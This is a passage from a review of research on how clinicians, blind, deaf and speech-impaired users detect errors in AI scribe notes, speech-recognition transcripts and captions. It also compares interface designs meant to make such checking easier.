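A clinician who cannot understand the patient has even less to check a note against. Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, interviewed 25 doctors at Davis, 18 of whom had used the scribe. Many described their approach as "trust but verify". But one had used it in visits held partly in Pashto, which the doctor did not speak, and had no way of verifying that the scribe understood it. The doctor told the interviewer, "I'm presuming that it's understanding Pashto".

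With an interpreter present, the clinician can compare the note with the interpreter's English, but this helps only if the interpreter was right. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested whether AI scribes carry interpreters' errors into their notes. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits as doctor, patient and interpreter, with 20 deliberate interpreting errors in the script. The researchers then played the recordings to two AI scribes and looked for the errors in the notes.

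| Interpreter's error | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| In the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In the clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All errors carried into the note | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The scribes mostly followed the English version, whether the doctor or the interpreter had spoken it. An English-speaking doctor would have heard the same version, so the interpreter's errors in the notes match the doctor's memory of the visit. When a patient complained that his throat itched and the interpreter said it was burning, both notes recorded burning, which the doctor would have remembered and confirmed. A doctor writing the note without a scribe would have made the same mistake, so this is not automation bias.

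The scribes sometimes made the interpreter's errors worse. A patient said that he didn't hear well and had ringing in one ear, but the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which recorded the omitted symptom as denied. In another scene, the doctor asked about black stools and bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding in the gut. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient answered no. Both notes stated that the patient had neither. A doctor who remembers asking about both and hearing "no" has good reason to accept this.

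A note can also record the doctor's words accurately and still miss a dangerous interpreting error. The doctor told a patient to take two painkillers every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. Both scribes recorded six hours. The researchers reasonably counted this as an error that did not reach the note, but the patient would have gone home with the wrong instructions, and nothing in the note would have shown it.

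A scribe that works in both languages could correct the interpreter's errors. One of the two scribes recorded a child's wheezing, which the interpreter had left out. But a doctor who had never heard about the wheezing might take it for a hallucination and delete it. Clinicians did not review the notes in the experiment, so we don't know what doctors would do. The experiment also used scripted Spanish and versions of the software from August 2025.

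### Is selective review good enough?

Doctors who don't read every line may be using their time sensibly. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that adds up to an hour and a half of editing. An unnoticed dosage error matters far more than a clumsy sentence, so it makes sense to read the risky passages closely and skim the rest.

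How well selective review works depends on whether doctors choose the right passages to check and notice the errors in them. Suppose users check 70% of documents, roughly the share reported in Romania, and catch 60% of the errors in those they check. If errors are spread evenly, they catch 42% of all errors (0.7 × 0.6). If they choose well and the documents they check contain 90% of the errors, they catch 54%. Even if those documents contained every error, they would catch only 60%, because they would still miss 40% of the errors in the text they read.

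The audit provides some support for selective reading. Five kinds of failure made up 345 of the 618 findings (56%): wrong or missing allergies and medicines, invented identities, missing diagnoses, examinations that never took place, and plans recorded as already carried out. Fox and colleagues recommend checking for these before signing. A short checklist could also help clinicians notice omissions, because "Does the note give the diagnosis I told the patient?" is easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" But the categories come from only three products, and all the missing-diagnosis findings came from one of them. Repeated findings of the same error also inflate the counts.

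There is less evidence that doctors read selectively in this way. One of the doctors at Davis, who said their trust in the scribe was perhaps too high, always checked the assessment and plan and tried to read the patient's history. That order is sensible for treatment decisions, but allergies, current medicines and examination findings usually appear elsewhere in a note, so this doctor could miss several of the failures the audit found most often. The Romanian survey did not ask which documents people left unchecked. They may have skipped short, routine letters, in which case checking 70% would be quite reasonable, or they may have skipped whatever arrived when they were busy.

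Selective review also does more harm when other people rely on the note. In their journal letter *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) point out that later notes, referrals and billing codes can repeat an error after the doctor signs. If the scribe leaves out breathlessness, the next clinician, who has no memory of the visit, may not know that the patient mentioned it. Doctors at Davis told Ketchersid and colleagues that they had already seen uncorrected errors in other doctors' notes. One worried about medical students using scribes, because the senior doctor who signs a student's note may never have asked the patient the same questions and would have to assume that the answers were right.

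## Blind, deaf and speech-impaired users checking transcripts

A doctor reviewing a scribe's note can see the text and change it easily, but many people who depend on speech software cannot do both. Blind people who dictate have to check the transcript by listening to a synthetic voice read it. Deaf people who read captions cannot compare them with the sound. People with impaired speech may know at once that a sentence is wrong, but correcting it can take more effort than saying it did.

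### Listening for errors

Blind people dictate more than sighted people do, partly because typing on a touchscreen with a screen reader (software that speaks what is on the screen) is slow. They spend much of the time they save on checking. Azenkot and Lee (2013), in *Exploring the Use of Speech Input by Blind People on Mobile Devices*, found that blind users spent 80% of their composing time editing. Their screen reader did not flag spelling mistakes or words the recogniser was unsure about, and users could not hear when "sight" had become "site" because the two words sound the same.

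In *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (2018), Hong and Findlater measured how many errors people miss by ear in four studies, all with sighted participants. Hong's dissertation, *Exploring Blind and Sighted Users' Interactions with Error-Prone Speech and Image Recognition* (2021), describes the studies in full. In the first, 24 people each read short phrases from a tablet, dictated them, and listened to a synthetic voice reading the recogniser's version at an ordinary speed. They then named any words that differed. They found only 44% of the errors, although the correct phrase was on the screen while they listened. About 19% of the errors they reported were false alarms.

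Half the participants were native English speakers, and Hong sorted the 183 errors this group missed. In 107 of them, neighbouring words had run together or split in the wrong place, as when "storm redoubles" became "stormy doubles". Another 57 were mix-ups between single words that sound similar, such as "he" and "she".

The native speakers did better at judging whether a phrase contained any error at all, and were right about 85% of the time. Knowing that a phrase is wrong would often be enough, because the user can dictate it again. But the 85% figure overstates how well they detected errors. In the set of phrases that the researchers reused for the later studies, 32.4% contained an error, so a person who accepted every phrase would have been right about 68% of the time.

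### Speed, pauses and repetition

In the other three studies, people recruited online read the correct phrase, listened to a recording of a synthetic voice reading the recogniser's version, and marked the differences. The researchers varied how the voice read the text.

| Change | Participants analysed | Effect on the share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking at 100, 200 or 300 words a minute | 52 | Lower at 300; similar at 100 and 200 |
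| Adding a pause of 1 or 150 milliseconds between words | 52 | Higher with either pause than with none |
| Varying the pause from 1 to 300 milliseconds | 40 | No significant difference |
| Playing the recording twice | 30 | No significant difference |

At 200 words a minute, adding the 150-millisecond pause between words raised the share of errors found by nearly a third. A one-millisecond pause, too short to hear as a silence, also helped, and a repeat of the comparison with 28 new participants confirmed this. The pause probably helps because it makes the software pronounce each word separately. Hong (2018) explains in *Accessible Human-Error Interactions in AI Applications for the Blind* that without the pause, "I don't know" sounds more like "I duno", and the listener can't tell where one word ends and the next begins. Separate words take longer to say, so even the one-millisecond pause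 made the recordings about 45% longer.

Playing the recording twice lengthened each trial from 6.4 to 9.3 seconds and had no measurable benefit. If people had missed errors mainly because their attention lapsed, a second hearing should have given them another chance to catch them. The lack of benefit makes sense if the words sounded the same both times. Hong treats this result as preliminary, and a study of 30 people could have missed a small benefit.

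Hong suggests that people listen at normal speed first, and replay the text with pauses if they suspect a mistake. This would save time, but it helps only with phrases the user finds suspicious. Slowing the voice only where the recogniser's confidence is low would not depend on the user's suspicion, provided that low confidence coincides with actual errors.

### Why experience didn't help blind listeners

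Blind people who use screen readers understand synthetic speech better than sighted people do, so they might catch more errors. Hong, Vaing and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* with 12 blind and 12 sighted people. Each participant made up short messages, rather than reading phrases aloud, in response to 30 situations, such as asking a housemate to check whether the oven was off. With the screen blank, participants heard each message read back once and said what differed from their own words.

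| | Blind participants | Sighted participants |
|---|---|---|
| Errors they identified exactly | 42% | 38% |
| Errors they noticed but described vaguely | 6% | 9% |
| Errors they missed | 52% | 52% |
| Reported errors that were false alarms | 28% | 44% |

The 42% and 38% are the shares of errors found. The differences in errors found and in false alarms were not statistically significant, but with 12 people in each group, a moderate advantage could have gone undetected.

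Familiarity with synthetic voices makes words easier to make out, but a recognition error is often a clear word, so to catch it listeners have to compare it with what they remember saying. The test also gave the blind participants little opportunity to use their skill, because the voice spoke at 175 words a minute and seven of them normally used a faster setting than the default. Another reason, Hong and colleagues suggest, is that most of the blind participants had never been able to check dictated text by eye, so they may seldom have learned which errors they had missed and may have come to trust the recogniser too much.

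Age could also have hidden an advantage for the blind participants, who were 50 years old on average, while the sighted participants were 22. Older people miss more errors of grammar and meaning when they proofread. If the same is true of listening, blind and sighted people of the same age might have differed more.

Similar sounds explain only some of the misses. Participants identified 37% of the errors that sounded like the original and 45% of those that didn't. They did well with names, identifying 35 of 54 errors (65%), perhaps because people expect recognisers to get names wrong. They identified 27 of the 46 errors in which words were missing (59%), but only 9 of the 51 in which the recogniser added words (18%).

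That 59% is close to the 62% of deletions that listeners found in another experiment when they had the correct sentence in print, so a fresh memory of a few words may be nearly as good as a printed reference for noticing gaps. But memory seemed to fail with longer text. Participants found 40% of the errors in the short messages, which averaged 23 words, but only 25% in three longer answers, which averaged 53. The long answers always came last and contained more errors, so length may not be the only cause.

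For more than 96% of the short messages, participants were certain or very certain that they had found every error. They had found only 37% of the errors when they were very certain, and 46% when they were certain. If an interface asked "Have you checked this carefully?", people who had missed more than half the errors would sincerely answer yes.

### Is this automation bias?

Hong and colleagues suggest that users may have missed errors partly through complacency, because the recogniser got about 96% of words right. They did not test this, so automation bias is only one possible cause of the misses. Testing it would require comparing how often users miss the same errors from a more reliable and a less reliable recogniser.

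Some evidence suggests that automation bias isn't the main cause. The participants' task was to look for errors, so they couldn't have decided not to check. Nine of the 12 blind participants also said they were deeply concerned about recognition errors, compared with five of the sighted participants, but the blind participants missed just as many. One blind participant said, "I don't want people to think that I'm stupid." Since they missed half the errors despite this concern, a better way of checking would probably help them more than a warning.

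Blind users also miss errors in object recognition. In Hong and Kacorri's *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), blind people using software that names objects in photographs identified only half of its errors, and did no better when they repeated the task. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), a study of how blind people verify such software, notes that users who can't detect errors may either trust a system too much or stop using it. Experiments that recruit current users leave out people who have stopped, who may include some of the most sceptical.

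### Reading captions without the sound

A deaf person reading captions can judge them only by whether they make sense and whether they match the picture. If a newsreader says "fifteen people were injured" and the caption says "fifty", the caption may still make sense and match the picture.

A deaf viewer who believes a wrong caption may have no other information to check it against, so calling this automation bias would stretch the term. The result is the same as a commission error, but more vigilance would not have prevented it. The term fits better when a reader in a meeting could ask the speaker to repeat something but doesn't because the caption looks right. It may also fit some hard-of-hearing people, who hear part of the speech and could check the caption against it.

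Video can help viewers notice caption errors only if the captions arrive in time. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, showed clips from live American television to 216 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Some clips had the original captions, which typically appeared 7 to 12 seconds late, and others had captions from a speech recogniser. The researchers also showed both kinds without the delay, and recogniser captions with a delay of about two seconds. Delay significantly worsened viewers' experience. At 150 words a minute, a delay of 7 to 12 seconds puts the caption about 18 to 30 words behind the speaker, so a name on the screen or a gesture that could have exposed an error may be gone when the caption appears.

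Viewers rated television and recogniser captions about equally. The researchers also compared the ratings with word error rate (WER) and with two measures that take account of how serious an error is:

- ACE2 gives more weight to errors in important words and to substitutions that are further from the original in meaning.
- NER has trained evaluators class each error by severity, with the original video to refer to, and also takes account of punctuation and speaker labels.

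All three matched viewers' ratings moderately or well for television captions, but much less well for captions from a speech recogniser. This may be because a recogniser's errors often read smoothly, so viewers don't mark the captions down for mistakes they can't see. People probably produced most of the television captions, and their errors may be easier to spot. Thompson and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other differences between the two kinds of caption could also explain the pattern.

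*Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf* (2017) also found word error rate (WER) inadequate. In its study of 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing users, a new measure was better than WER at predicting how much errors affect the usefulness of captions. But usefulness scores and satisfaction ratings don't measure whether viewers notice errors. A viewer who believes an incorrect "fifty" may give the caption the top rating and report understanding everything. To measure detection, researchers would have to ask viewers what the speaker said or which words seem doubtful, and compare the answers with the recording.

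Reading ability also affects who can check a transcript by whether it makes sense. Many deaf people use a sign language first and written English second, and they may find it harder to tell a recognition error from an unfamiliar English idiom. Berke, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of Imperfect Captioning Tools by Deaf or Hard-of-Hearing Users*, examined which questions reveal differences in caption quality and whether they work equally well at different levels of literacy. A question that works only for fluent readers could make captions look adequate for less fluent readers when they aren't.

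### Marking the doubtful words

Deaf readers can't check captions against the audio, but captions could mark the words the recogniser is unsure about. Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested this with videos of simulated business meetings in which about 23% of the captioned words were wrong. First, 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing people viewed 12 styles of marking. Then 107 people compared plain captions with captions that marked uncertain words in italics, underlining, or bold yellow text.

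Participants liked the idea of marked captions at first, but after seeing them, 86.4% ranked the plain version first. Their most common complaint was that the markings were distracting, since they were already dividing their attention between the text and the other person's face. They also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although the error rates were the same.

Later work sometimes reports the 2017 result differently. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) describes the 2017 participants as preferring italics, underlining and bold yellow text. Those styles advanced from the pilot, but participants then preferred plain captions to all of them. In the newer project, deaf and hard-of-hearing students helped design captions for class and chose red squiggly lines over underlining because the squiggly lines were familiar from word processors.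 Their choice shows which mark they liked, but not whether they wanted uncertain words marked during a whole lesson.

Participants' lower opinion of marked captions could be an advantage, because when almost a quarter of the words are wrong, a reader who trusts the captions less may be judging them more accurately. Some participants said that the marks made them more aware of errors. But Berke and colleagues asked only about preference and helpfulness. People's opinion of a warning can differ from how well it works, so these answers don't show whether participants believed fewer wrong words when they saw the marks.

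Another approach is to mark the words that are probably right, so that readers can concentrate on the reliable parts. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) cites a study in which this improved readers' confidence and comprehension, and others in which colour-coded text made no significant difference. Confidence alone would be a poor goal, since highlighting a wrong word could make a reader surer of it.

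A mark is also useful only if the reader can act on it. In a meeting, someone who sees a dose or date marked as doubtful can ask the speaker to confirm it. A television viewer can only treat the sentence with caution, and may miss the next caption while wondering about a word. Readers might therefore want marks in a saved transcript even if they reject them in live captions.

### Errors that reflect on the speaker

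Caption errors can also affect people who never see the captions. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) had 207 Americans watch one-minute extracts from talks by Indian entrepreneurs. Each person saw one talk with accurate subtitles and one with subtitles from a recogniser that got about 31% of words wrong. The researchers used a voice generator to give the same speakers either an American or an Indian accent.

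Errors lowered the speaker's average rating for clear speech and knowledge of the subject from about 3.9 to 3.5 out of 5, and the rating of the talk's content from about 4.2 to 3.8. The drop was similar for both accents, although the generated American voices may not have sounded fully American. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues found no effect of errors on opinions of the speaker, but it controlled less for differences between speakers, which may explain the conflicting results.

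These viewers were not selected for deafness and had the sound on, so they could hear the correct words. Kadoma and colleagues did not establish whether the viewers blamed the speaker or the software, or whether the errors made the talks harder to follow. The experiment also doesn't show whether deaf viewers would judge speakers more harshly, because the captions may be their only access to the words, or less harshly, because they have seen many bad captions.

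It also used subtitles so poor that few people could have missed the errors. A plausible error could attribute a false claim to a speaker without making them seem confused. Speakers often can't see the captions, so they can't object. Even if viewers penalise everyone equally for each error, people whose speech is recognised poorly will be penalised more, because their captions will contain more errors.

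### When the speaker can't easily correct the text

Speech recognisers are trained mainly on typical speech, so they are more likely to make errors when illness or injury has altered someone's pronunciation, rhythm or pauses. For example, when Koenecke and colleagues transcribed interviews, hallucinations were slightly more common for speakers with aphasia than for other speakers.

Hong and Findlater's first study shows how a higher recognition error rate leaves more errors in the checked text, although it involved foreign accents, not impaired speech. The recogniser got 7% of words wrong for native speakers and 22% for non-native speakers, and the share of errors the two groups found didn't differ significantly. If both groups find 44% of the errors, about four per 100 words remain for native speakers and about 12 for non-native speakers, who also have to make three times as many corrections.

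Adapting the recogniser to the speaker will probably help more than asking the speaker to check transcripts more carefully. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) describes a captioning system that adapts to deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers while they talk with hearing people. Thompson and colleagues cite it as evidence that such adaptation can reduce word error rates. The hearing partners help correct the captions, which saves the speaker some work but relies on people who may not know what the speaker meant.

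Some communication aids recognise impaired speech and repeat it in a clear synthetic voice. Hong and colleagues cite one that Mark Hawley's team built for people with severe speech impairments. Other aids let people type with a switch or their gaze, and the software predicts the rest of the word or sentence. Users of these aids may accept a sentence even when it is wrong.

Suppose someone suggests that a man's brother visit him, and the man, who types with his eyes, wants to reply, "I'd rather see my sister on Sunday". After he types a few letters, his communication aid offers "I'd like to see my sister on Sunday". He notices that this doesn't say he would prefer his sister to his brother, but he accepts it because he is tired, the other person is waiting, and changing it would take half a minute. That person may conclude that he wants to see both his brother and his sister.

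A user may notice an error and leave it because correcting it isn't worth the effort, not because he trusts the machine too much. In a log of accepted sentences, he looks the same as someone who never noticed. If a user detects 90% of errors but thinks only half of those are worth correcting, 45% get corrected (0.9 × 0.5). Training this user to be more vigilant would lead him to correct few additional errors, while an easier way to change one word could halve the number that remain.

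Aids that rewrite a few rough words into a polished sentence can make errors harder for the listener to notice. "Sister Sunday, not brother" is clumsy but unambiguous. A fluent version can lose the "not", and the listener no longer has the rough words that might have prompted a question. The listener, rather than the user, may then show automation bias by taking the polished sentence as the person's exact meaning and not questioning a surprising answer.

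### Confirming sentences decoded from the brain

Speech brain-computer interfaces decode words from brain activity while a person tries to speak. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card and colleagues (2024) implanted 256 electrodes in a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the system was 97.5% accurate, and he used it to converse at about 32 words a minute.

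At 97.5% word accuracy, about 22% of ten-word sentences would contain an error if errors were independent (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower, but users still need a way to indicate whether the software decoded each sentence correctly.

When researchers give someone a sentence to say, they can calculate accuracy exactly. In free conversation, only the user knows the intended words, so the user's confirmation is both the safeguard against errors and the measure of accuracy. If people accept sentences that are only close to what they meant, the system will look more accurate than it is. If the software also learns from accepted sentences, it will learn some of its own mistakes.

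Confirmation is harder still for people who can answer only yes or no, by a small movement or a brain signal that software has to interpret. Suppose a decoder gets 75 of 100 sentences right and the user always knows which ones, but the software reads the user's yes or no correctly only 80% of the time. If the user also tires and leaves 30% of the prompts unanswered, which sentences are accepted will also depend on how the software treats a missing answer.

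| Situation | Right sentences accepted, of 75 | Wrong sentences accepted, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| User answers every prompt | 60 | 5 |
| 30% unanswered, silence counts as yes | 64.5 | 11 |
| 30% unanswered, silence counts as no | 42 | 3.5 |

Counting silence as yes more than doubles the number of wrong sentences accepted, even though the user judged every sentence correctly. Counting it as no blocks most wrong sentences but also rejects 33 right ones, which the tired user then has to produce again. A third option, "no answer", would let the software wait or ask a partner to come back later. These numbers are invented, and studies would still need to measure how often fatigue causes such errors in practice.

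### A partner's guess

Family members and carers often finish sentences for someone who communicates slowly. Like a good speech recogniser, they are usually right, which saves a lot of effort. But when they ask "You mean you're cold?", a yes can mean that the guess is right, that it is close enough, or that the person is too tired to go on. If they hold the device or interpret the person's signal, their expectations can also affect whether they see a yes.

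This hardly matters for a question about a blanket, but it matters a great deal for consent to an operation. The partner could ask the question again later in the opposite form, for example "Do you want to have the operation?" and then "Do you want to go without it?". If the person answers yes to both, at least one yes was not agreement. A yes followed by a no is better evidence of consent, though still not proof if the signal is unreliable. Asking twice also uses some of the person's limited energy, so it makes sense to reserve it for decisions that would be hard to undo.

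These effects of fatigue and guessing are inferred from how the conversation works, not measured. An experiment could measure them by giving users something specific to communicate, such as the contents of a picture their partner can't see. Researchers could then compare the accepted sentence with the picture and, after the user has rested, ask whether they had noticed any difference. The answers would distinguish users who missed the error from those who noticed it but let it pass.

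## What the confirmation screen shows

Someone who types with their eyes may leave an error uncorrected because fixing it takes half a minute. Looking for errors also takes effort, and the screen largely determines how much. A doctor who doubts a transcribed dose may be able to replay the audio with one click, may have to search a 20-minute recording for it, or may have nothing to check the dose against. If checking is easy enough, people may do it even when a sentence looks right.

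### Editing a draft or typing afresh

The most basic choice is whether to show the recogniser's text at all. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues compared four screens in *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*. Nine people, from skilled transcribers to crowd workers, transcribed difficult passages from four TED talks in segments of up to 15 words.

| Screen | Average word error rate of the result |
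|---|---|
| None (the recogniser's draft, unchecked) | 17.6% |
| Empty box | 21.2% |
| Draft to edit | 13.1% |
| Draft to edit, with doubtful words in red | 13.4% |
| Empty box, with the draft above it and doubtful words in red | 14.4% |

The differences between the three screens that showed a draft were not statistically significant. People who typed without a draft made more errors than the recogniser, mainly because the crowd workers struggled. Those who edited a draft lowered the error rate by only about a quarter, even though they could replay each segment with a click.

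Editors left more errors where the draft had more. Some of these passages were hard to make out, since people typing without a draft also did worse on them. But errors rose more steeply for editors, which suggests that some wrong words survived because they were already on the screen. People who had to retype every word with the draft in view were less affected by its errors, and they produced better text than editors once more than roughly 20–30% of the draft's words were wrong.

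Editing was about twice as fast as typing. Sperber and colleagues estimated the time in seconds per word as follows, leaving out about a second more for each word the transcriber gets wrong:

editing = 1.81 + 3.9 × (share of words retyped)

typing afresh = 0.91 + 3.9

Editing has more fixed overhead than typing because the user has to check the draft and move between its errors. For a ten-word segment with two wrong words, editing takes about 26 seconds and typing 48. With eight wrong words, editing takes 49 seconds and is no longer faster. In a simpler version of the model, the two methods take equal time when 67% of the words are wrong.

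Other researchers put the break-even error rate much lower. In *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016), crowd workers did worse starting from a draft unless its word error rate was under 30%. Sperber and colleagues cite professional stenographers who preferred to type from scratch when the rate was above 25%. Typing speed could explain much of the gap. If each typed word took 1.3 seconds instead of 3.9 and the fixed times stayed the same, the formulas would give a break-even point of about 31%. In *The Effects of Errors in Speech Transcription*, Bao, Ahmed and Stuerzlinger found no significant effect on users' performance when they injected 33% errors, but participants' comments suggested that the choice of phrases might have caused this result.

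The best current recognisers stay well below all these error rates on ordinary speech, so editing will usually save time. The threshold still matters for noisy recordings, impaired speech and specialist vocabulary. According to the 2016 study, transcriptionists may not realise when a draft is too poor to be worth editing.

Edited medical notes stay close to the draft as well. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) compared drafts from a scribe at Included Health, an American telehealth provider, with the notes that clinicians submitted. The clinicians had mainly shortened the text without changing its meaning. Like the unedited notes at Davis, this result doesn't show whether the drafts were accurate. The researchers also treated the submitted notes as correct, so an invented symptom that a clinician overlooked would count as correct.

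### How much text, and when

A single "Accept" button under a whole note lets a doctor approve every sentence after reading one. If the screen asks about smaller pieces, each approval covers only a few words that the user can still remember. In the listening test by Hong and colleagues, people found a smaller share of the errors in longer answers, although length may not have been the only cause.

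The piece of text shown can also be too small, because the clue to an error may be in the next sentence. Sperber and colleagues kept the surrounding text on the screen for this reason. None of these experiments varied the amount of text while keeping the errors the same, so the best size is unknown.

A small screen can limit how much of a transcription the user sees at once. Vertanen and Kristensson (2009), in *Parakeet*, tested dictation on a handheld computer that showed each word in its own column of buttons. Only 2% of the sentences fitted on the screen, so users had to scroll to check the rest, even though the recogniser had got 82 of the 273 sentences completely right. They suggest showing the whole sentence on one screen first and opening the correction tools only if the user needs them.

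People who dictate can review the text while they speak, just afterwards or much later. They remember their words best while speaking, but reviewing then interrupts their thoughts. In *Typist Experiment* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), ten pairs of people took turns dictating a 70- to 80-word picture description for their partner to type. Speakers found it easier to review and edit when they could see the text, but some preferred not to see it because their thoughts flowed more freely. A dictation program could hide the text until the speaker pauses. The experiment didn't measure how many errors speakers caught, so it is unclear whether hiding the text would reduce accuracy.

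*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a system in which a group of non-professionals corrects live captions together during a talk. Their corrections could raise accuracy enough for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers to rate the captions as understandable. However, waiting for corrections puts the captions further behind the speaker, and if they appear immediately, readers may have moved on before a word changes.

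### Audio behind each word

Linking each word to its place in the recording lets users quickly check any word they doubt. This should work particularly well for hallucinations, because a user who clicks on an invented sentence will hear silence or something unrelated. O'Kane and colleagues describe a recogniser that turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. Playing a few seconds of the recording would have revealed the error.

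All four of Sperber's screens had click-to-play audio, so that experiment doesn't show how many more errors people catch with it than without it. There are also several situations in which it can't help or may mislead:

- A deleted word has nothing to click on. If "has no pain" has become "has pain", a player that jumps from "has" to "pain" may skip the "no". Playing the whole phrase avoids this.
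- The recording contains only what people said. If a patient points to a rash, the audio can't confirm which arm it was on. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* got round this by saying the side aloud so that the scribe would record it.
- Unclear audio can seem to match a wrong draft that the listener has already read.
- The recording may be gone. O´Kane and colleagues note that products differ in how long they keep audio, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Deleting it only after the clinician signs would allow playback during the review and still limit how long sensitive recordings exist.

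### Links from a note to its source

Because a scribe's note is a paraphrase, software has to link whole statements, not single words, to the passages that support them. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested such links on AI summaries of medical notes. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the software highlighted the matching passage in the original beside it. Twenty people, mostly from a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about the notes, half of them with the links and half without.

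On questions about hallucinated content, correct answers rose from 12.5% without links to 70% with them. On questions about summaries that experts had verified, they rose from 75% to 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even without links, participants had both the summary and the original, so evidently they needed help finding the relevant line as well as access to the source.

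The questions required participants to notice and resolve disagreements between the two texts, so the 70% applies when people have a reason to check. A doctor signing a note may never point at the wrong phrase. Suppose users catch 70% of errors when they open the link and 12.5% when they don't. They would then catch about 41% of errors if they opened the links for half the wrong statements (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 12.5%), and about 18% if they opened one in ten.

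How often clinicians open such links in everyday work appears to be unknown. Research on chatbots suggests that people open them mainly when already suspicious. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that, across 1,976 chatbot answers with references, people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Distrust may have led them to check, or what they read may have lowered their trust. If distrust came first, users will seldom open the links they most need to check, those behind plausible errors.

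Links can also be wrong or unhelpful. Kambhamettu and colleagues had a language model write the summary and then match its statements to passages, so the links don't record where a statement came from. Experts judged 129 of 159 links completely correct and 12 incorrect; the other 18 differed slightly in meaning from the source. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers about police reports and other documents. One passage named an officer but didn't make clear whether he had used force, which was the question. Longer passages give more context but take longer to read, and one participant said that highlighting the relevant sentences within them helped a lot. When links were missing or poor, participants often used keyword search instead, which works badly when a summary uses different words from its source.

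A statement missing from the summary has no link to open. To help readers find omissions, the screen can show which parts of the source the summary covers. In the Kambhamettu design, holding down a key highlights all of those parts, so any text left unhighlighted may have been left out. The experiment did not test whether readers found omissions this way.

Even a screen that flags missing content may not change the result much. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources at about eight seconds per source sentence, or 20 minutes for a 150-sentence conversation. They identified about half the omissions unaided. When software also flagged likely omissions, the clinicians and the flags together covered 79%, but that figure includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The clinicians' own detection did not improve significantly,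 and editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. An AI model measured that reduction, and three clinicians are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Alternative readings

A screen can also show the other words the recogniser considered. Vertanen and Kristensson displayed up to four alternatives beneath each word and a button to delete it. Their four participants lowered the word error rate from 16.2% to 1.2% while sitting indoors, and from 25.6% to 2.2% while walking outside. The buttons offered everything needed to correct 27 of the sentences, and participants corrected 26 of those without the keyboard.

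These participants read aloud sentences the researchers had given them, and could display a sentence again if they forgot it. The experiment therefore shows that alternatives make known errors easy to correct. It is weak evidence that alternatives help people notice errors, because someone dictating their own letter has no correct version to check against.

Many programs show alternatives only after the user selects a word, which can't help with an error the user hasn't noticed. Always showing them might help, because a doctor who has skimmed past "hydroxyzine" could see "hydralazine" underneath and recognise it as the right drug. In a small study by Luz and colleagues, which Sperber and colleagues cite, people missed slightly fewer errors with a screen that offered alternatives. The screen also highlighted doubtful words, so either feature could have been responsible.

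Showing more words also gives the user more to read. Murad and Munteanu (2019), in *Effects of WER on ASR Correction Interfaces for Mobile Text Entry*, gave ten students up to eight candidates for each word of a short text message. The students felt overwhelmed, and by the time they had read all the options, they had often forgotten what they had dictated, which they needed to remember to check the transcription. They took an average of 91 seconds to correct one message in which 44% of the words were wrong.

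The list of alternatives also often lacks the right word. Sperber and colleagues cite research in which such lists contained the correct word for only a third of errors in English. If a draft has 12 errors and the user notices six, the user could correct about two of them from the lists. Sperber and colleagues also cite evidence that users choose a poor alternative when the right one is missing. Offering a few alternatives for drug names and numbers only, with an easy way to type something else, would limit both problems.

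### Separate fields for critical items

A screen can also take the most important details out of the prose and show each in its own box. For a medical note, these might be the drug, the dose, the side of the body, the patient's name, and anything the patient denied, such as an allergy. O'Kane and colleagues recommend a similar checklist for dental notes, including diagnosis, medication, units, tooth numbers, and left or right.

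This should help because a labelled box shows the user what to check, and an empty one shows that content is missing. A dose such as "50 mg" should also be harder to skim past on its own than in a fluent sentence. Software can check a field automatically, for example by rejecting a dose without a unit. Allergies, medicines and patient identity, where Fox and colleagues found many of the scribes' errors, fit easily into boxes. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* recommends targeted review of the mistakes that scribes predictably make, such as attributing a statement to the wrong speaker or keeping something that the speaker later corrected.

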